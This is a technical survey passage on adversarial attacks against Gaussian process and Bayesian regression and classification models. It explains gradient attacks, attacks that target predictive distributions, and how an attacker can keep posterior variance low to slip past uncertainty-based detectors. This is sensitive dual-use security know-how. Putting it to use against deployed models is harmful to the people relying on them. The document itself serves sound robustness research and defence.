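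The simplest attack takes one step, moving every coordinate by the full γ, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at x*. For neural networks, this attack is known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the mean were linear over T, no attack could do better, because this step would reach the best corner of the box. Projected gradient descent instead takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and returning to the nearest point of T whenever a step leaves the region.

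In the two-observation model at x* = 1 with γ = 0.5, an attacker trying to lower the prediction steps to x = 0.5, where it reaches its true minimum of 0.578. Trying to raise the prediction, the attacker steps to x = 1.5, past the peak at 1.2, and the prediction falls from 0.896 to 0.869. Small steps would have stopped at the peak.

An attack that takes small steps can also miss the minimum. Let x* = 1.3 and γ = 1.5, so that T = [−0.2, 2.8]. The mean is 0.917 at x* and decreases to the right, so an attacker who follows the slope ends at x = 2.8, where the mean is 0.204. The minimum over T is −0.248, at x = −0.2, but the mean has a peak between x* and that point, so following the slope down from x* doesn't reach it. The attack lowers the prediction by 0.713, when a drop of 1.166 is possible. Restarting from other points in T makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

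The largest change that an attack achieves is only a lower bound on the smallest δ for which the model is robust, so a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust.

In an early demonstration with GP classifiers, Patanè and colleagues compared branch and bound with a one-step gradient attack by Grosse, Pfaff, Smith and Backes on four test points, enlarging T until the classification could change. Branch and bound found adversarial inputs in all four cases. The attack found none for a synthetic two-dimensional point and a handwritten 8, and it underestimated the worst case for a picture of a shirt. At the synthetic point, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so a larger γ didn't help. The attack succeeded on the spam example, where the model was locally linear. Four chosen points can't show how often such attacks fail, and projected gradient descent might have done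 better.

### When the data leave the gradient flat

When the training inputs lie on a line, plane or other linear subspace of the input space, the gradient of a GP's posterior mean at any point on that subspace has no component perpendicular to it. This happens, for example, when two sensors always give the same reading. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) prove the result for any number of observations in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. It follows from the formula above, where every arrow xᵢ − x connects two points of the subspace, so the sum of the arrows also lies in it.

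The cancellation depends on all inputs sharing one length-scale. Suppose the two sensors always agree, so the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, but the modeller assigns them length-scales of 1 and 0.5. Dividing each coordinate by its squared length-scale turns the vector (c, c) into (c, 4c), which no longer points along the line. This is a serious restriction because separate length-scales are common in practice, although the gradient still vanishes in directions that are perpendicular to the line after rescaling. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for curved surfaces, because distant training points have little influence on the prediction.

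The posterior mean can change along a direction in which its gradient at the test point is zero. If the two-observation model is given a second input that is 0 in both observations, the posterior mean becomes the old curve multiplied by exp(−x₂²/2). At (1, 0) its slope in the x₂ direction is zero, but raising x₂ to 0.5 lowers the mean from 0.896 to 0.791, and raising it to 1 lowers the mean to 0.544. An attacker can find a useful gradient by starting a short distance from x*. For a kernel that depends only on the dot product xᵀx′, however, the mean is constant in directions perpendicular to the training inputs.

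The theorem also applies only to the posterior mean. The data contain no information about the slope of f in the x₂ direction at (1, 0), so the slope's posterior standard deviation is 1, the same as under the prior. A function drawn from the posterior has probability 0.51 of changing by more than 0.32 between (1, 0) and (1, 0.5).

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the theorem by comparing a GP, a Bayesian neural network and an ordinary network on a regression problem with two inputs and data on the line x₁ = x₂. On the line, the perpendicular gradient was zero for the GP and close to zero for the Bayesian network, but often not for the ordinary network. The gradient's posterior variance stayed positive, as expected. Away from the line, the GP's perpendicular gradient was larger when they assumed less observation noise.

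Their theorem carries over to Bayesian networks because infinitely wide ones behave like GPs. On images of digits and clothing, finite Bayesian networks generally withstood three gradient-based attacks better than ordinary networks did. They also resisted an attack that estimates the gradient from repeated queries. Among more than 1,000 networks, more accurate ones tended to be more robust when the posterior was accurately sampled, but less robust when it was approximated by variational inference, which takes less computation. These measurements are for neural network classifiers. A 2025 paper that develops attacks specifically for Bayesian models reports that Feng and colleagues (2024) found Bayesian averaging doesn't guarantee robustness.

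### Attacks on a prediction or a whole distribution

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) considers an attacker who can move the input by at most a given Euclidean distance, here called the budget. The attacker wants a specific outcome instead of the largest possible change, either moving a point prediction towards a target G or making the whole predictive distribution resemble a target distribution.

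For the first goal, the attacker chooses a function g and minimises

(E[g(x, y)] − G)²,

where the expectation is over the predictive distribution at the altered input x. With g = y, this is an attack on the mean. If g is 1 when y exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise, the attack targets the probability that triggers an alarm. Arce and colleagues also list quantiles among the possible targets, but a quantile isn't the expectation of a fixed function, so this objective doesn't cover it directly.

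For most Bayesian models, the expectation has no formula, so the attacker must estimate it from samples. The gradient of the objective is twice the product of the gap, E[g] − G, and the gradient of E[g]. Estimating both factors from the same sample would bias the product, because their errors would be correlated. The first algorithm of Arce and colleagues therefore draws a separate sample for each factor. It then takes a step to reduce the gap. If the new input exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted input.

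For the second goal, the attacker minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target distribution to the predictive one. It is zero when the two match and grows as the predictive distribution gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the target. Its gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and a ratio of sample averages is biased even when each average is unbiased.

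The second algorithm removes this bias by writing the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, one for each doubling of the sample. It chooses one correction at random, computes it as the difference between the estimate from a full sample and the average of the estimates from its two halves, and divides it by the probability of having chosen it. On average, adding this to the rough estimate gives the exact gradient. Larger samples are rare enough that the expected computation stays finite.

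GP regression with Gaussian noise needs neither algorithm. The mean has an exact gradient, and if the target is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the divergence is

½ ln(s²(x)/v) + (v + (m − μ̄(x))²)/(2s²(x)) − ½,

where s²(x) is the predictive variance. Suppose an attacker wants to keep the mean at x = 1 in the two-observation model but make the predictive variance four times as large. Moving the input to 2 raises the variance from 0.191 to 0.762, almost exactly the desired value. The mean also falls, from 0.896 to 0.617, so the attack isn't perfect, but the divergence drops from 0.81 to 0.05.

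### The regression experiments

Arce and colleagues tested their attacks on Bayesian linear regression and Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian linear regression is a special case of GP regression, because f(x) = xᵀβ with independent standard Gaussian priors on the coefficients β is a GP with kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′. The posterior mean has the same gradient everywhere, so the best attack moves the input along the vector of estimated coefficients. The attacker can reach a target prediction if and only if its distance from the original prediction is at most the budget times the length of that vector.

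The first test used 1,000 observations and true coefficients of −1 and 2. The sampled attack closely matched the exact solution, but the reported distances don't fit the model. The paper states that a move of about 0.2 raised a prediction from −0.5 to 1.9 and that about 0.3 was enough to reach the target of 3. With coefficients near −1 and 2, the coefficient vector has a length of about 2.24, so a move of 0.2 can raise the prediction by at most about 0.45. Reaching 3 would take a move of about 1.57.

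On three real data sets, the attacker tried to move the predicted mean to twice the average response. The table gives root mean squared distances, first from the attacker's target and then from the true response.

| Data set | To target: no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | To truth: no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 |
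| Energy efficiency | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| California housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 |

The attacks do serious damage, but some of the altered predictions would be easy to notice. The wine scores run from 3 to 8 and average about 5.9, so the target is nearly 12. An attack that comes within 1.39 of that target produces predictions above 10, which a simple output check would reject. With a budget of 0.2, typical predictions are below 8 and would pass.

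The linear kernel makes this kind of attack easier because a linear prediction can grow without limit. But the mean in the two-observation model never exceeds 0.924, so no input could double the prediction at x = 1.

In the attacks on the whole distribution, the target had twice the mean and four times the variance of the original. A budget of 0.5 reduced the average divergence from 20.0 to 8.4 for wine and from 31.5 to 15.8 for energy. For housing, it was 4.00 without an attack, 0.82 with a budget of 0.2 and 0.89 with a budget of 0.5. The best attack can't get worse as the budget grows, because every input allowed by the smaller budget is still available. The increase from 0.82 to 0.89 is within sampling error, but these searches also don't always find the optimum.

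Attacks on the variance alone were harder. With 1,000 observations, almost all the predictive variance came from noise, which the attacker can't change by moving the input. With 10 observations, the attacks moved inputs away from the data, where the posterior variance is larger. Even then, a budget of 1 was not enough to quadruple the variance at a point among the training data.

Arce and colleagues also report that attacks on the variance can succeed with 1,000 observations if the two inputs are strongly correlated. The data then vary little in one direction, so the model is more uncertain in that direction. According to the variance formula for their linear model, though, an attack with a budget of 2 can increase the variance by only about 5%. A GP with a squared exponential kernel would be much more vulnerable, because its posterior variance returns to the prior variance within a few length-scales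 of the data in any direction.

### Attacks with a neural network and partial knowledge

In the neural network example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The model is a Bayesian neural network with three hidden neurons, and a wine with score y has a market value of exp(y²/100), less its production cost. The true measurements give an expected value of about 1.4. An attack with a budget of 0.5 raised this to the target of 3, while the one-step attack needed a larger budget and was less stable. A value of 3 corresponds to a score slightly above 10, which is impossible. An attack on the whole distribution with a budget of 0.7 raised the probability of a score above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

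The shape of the perturbation region determined which measurements the attacker changed. When Arce and colleagues limited the Euclidean distance to 0.3, the attack changed all 11 measurements. When they instead limited the sum of absolute changes to 0.3, it changed six, and two of those accounted for 0.257 of the total. A developer could protect these two measurements first. The Euclidean attack also moved one measurement from 0.006 to −0.127. If the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the listed values suggest, −0.127 is outside the range of real wines.

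Attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as those with full knowledge. With a budget of 0.5, attackers with a third of the training data missed the target value by 0.73. Those who knew only the seven most predictive inputs missed it by 0.43, and those who knew only the seven least predictive missed it by 1.36, not much better than the initial gap of about 1.6. In the linear model, an attacker with different data and a different prior never managed to increase the variance. Because secrecy helped much more in the linear model than in the network, it would be risky to rely on it.

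### Whether the variance exposes an attack

Adversarial inputs often lie away from the data, where a GP has a high posterior variance, so a user could reject every input whose variance exceeds a threshold. Cardelli and colleagues examined this idea in 2019 on the MNIST data set of handwritten digits. They treated the labels as regression targets and used the kernel of an infinitely wide neural network. The model classified 77% of the test images correctly with 100 training images and 95% with 2,000.

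For three test images, Cardelli and colleagues let the pixels in one patch change by up to 0.15, bounded the largest posterior variance among the resulting images, and divided the bound by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose consistently as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, but fell rapidly and then levelled off as the number of layers grew from 1 to 10. They concluded that more data can make adversarial images easier to detect, but that more complex architectures may undo the benefit.

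The two-input version of the small model shows why data can raise the ratio. At (1, 0) the posterior variance is 0.091, and at (1, 0.5) it is 0.292, about three times as large. More observations with x₂ = 0 would shrink the first variance toward zero, but the second could never fall below 1 − exp(−0.25) = 0.221 because no observation is close to it, so the ratio would grow without limit.

Whether a variance threshold would catch an attack depends on the smallest variance among the inputs in T that do enough harm, not on the largest variance in T, because the attacker can choose the harmful input with the lowest variance. In the original model, if the attacker changes the input from 0.5 to 1, the mean rises by 0.318, while the posterior variance falls from 0.249 to 0.091. Any upper limit on the variance that rejects the altered input would therefore also reject the original one. A limit could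 also reject an input accidentally changed from 1 to 1.5, even though the mean hardly changes.

Bortolussi and colleagues argue that a well-designed attack easily fools detectors based on uncertainty, citing a paper by Carlini and Wagner (2017) and *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) by Grosse, Pfaff, Smith and Backes.

In a newer test, Arce and colleagues directly attacked the uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian neural network. They trained it on MNIST digits and also showed it images of letters, for which its uncertainty should have been higher. Without an attack, the predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly the class probabilities are spread, was low for digits and higher for letters. An attack with a budget of 0.5 nearly removed the difference. Raising the entropy on digits was easier than lowering it on letters. When a user kept only the images with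 the lowest entropy, the attack sharply reduced accuracy on them, whatever share the user kept.

These experiments use classifiers with approximate posteriors, so the numbers don't apply to GP regression. The attacker's advantage still applies, because a GP's variance is a smooth, known function of the input. The attacker can use the gradients of the mean and variance to maximise the change in the mean while keeping the variance within a limit.

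### What made GP classifiers more robust

Apart from the water-quality model, Patanè and colleagues tested robustness only in classification. For 50 random test points from each data set, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest values of a class probability over T. The posterior of a GP classifier isn't Gaussian, so they compared two Gaussian approximations. The Laplace approximation matches the posterior at its peak. Expectation propagation, which is usually more accurate, repeatedly adjusts the mean and variance to account for each observation in turn.

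With γ = 0.1, models fitted with expectation propagation were consistently more robust, by a factor of about five on the synthetic data and on images of the digits 3 and 8. The difference was smallest for spam. Robustness also improved when the kernel's parameters were trained for more rounds (10, 40, then 100). Patanè and colleagues attribute both effects to a better estimate of the posterior.

Their measure may account for part of the improvement. With a probit link, lowering the latent value from 3 to 2 reduces the class probability by 0.02, but lowering it from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces it by 0.38. A more confident classifier can therefore have a narrower range of probabilities even if its latent function varies just as much. GP regression has no such link, and its posterior is exact when the noise is Gaussian, so the comparison of approximations doesn't apply to it. More training of the kernel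 might reduce robustness in regression if it shortened the length-scale.

For sparse GPs, Patanè and colleagues tested three approximations on training sets of 250 to 7,500 images. More training data generally improved robustness with two of them, though one of these became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 images and lost some of that improvement. With the third, robustness got slightly worse on digits and stayed about the same on clothing. The number of inducing points had little effect on robustness. Accuracy improved with more data or more inducing points, by about 2 percentage points on digits and 6 on clothing, so accuracy and robustness often improved together.

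Bounds can also help an attacker choose which inputs to change. Patanè and colleagues ranked the pixels of six images by how much each could shift the bounds on the class probabilities, then compared this ranking with one from LIME, a tool that explains predictions with a local linear approximation. In some cases, an attacker who followed LIME's ranking had to change more than three times as many pixels to alter the classification as one who followed the bounds-based ranking. In those cases, a test based on LIME's ranking would have overestimated the model's robustness.

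### Training for robustness

A modeller can also try to make the fitted function less sensitive. Adversarial training, the standard approach for neural networks, replaces the loss on each training example with the worst loss that a bounded perturbation of its input can cause. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from a single fitted model to a posterior distribution.

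In linear regression, the worst perturbation has a formula. Moving the input by a distance r along the coefficient vector β changes the prediction by r‖β‖, and the attacker chooses the direction that increases the error. The squared error for one example becomes

(|y − βᵀx| + r‖β‖)².

For an error of 0.3, a coefficient vector of length 2 and r = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the squared error in the Gaussian likelihood with this loss, then combine the likelihood with the prior as usual. The resulting robust posterior gives less weight to large coefficients. It no longer has a simple formula, so they sample from it.

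The robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary posterior on all seven regression data sets tested, with r = 0.1 for both training and attack, but the gains were small. The loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218 on the abalone data and from 1.191 to 1.177 on California housing. On three data sets, the improvement was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On clean inputs, the robust posterior was slightly worse on five data sets and slightly better on two.

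Unlike the bounds on μ̄ over T, their certificates limit, with a chosen probability, the loss on new data under attack, averaged over inputs and over the posterior. They don't guarantee anything about a particular x*. They also require a small prior variance. With d standardised inputs, it must be less than about σ²/(2d), where σ² is the noise variance. The main comparison on real data used 1/d, which doesn't meet this condition, because the noise variance would have to be more than twice the total variance of the output.

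Sabanayagam and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no notion of an adversarially robust GP existed yet. Their method covers the linear kernel, for which ‖β‖ is the kernel norm of f. Robust training therefore penalises the quantity that limits how fast the posterior mean can change. With a nonlinear kernel, there is no general formula for the worst perturbation of a training input, so a modeller would have to search for it again whenever the function changed. If the search missed the worst input, the training loss would be too low, for the same reason that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.
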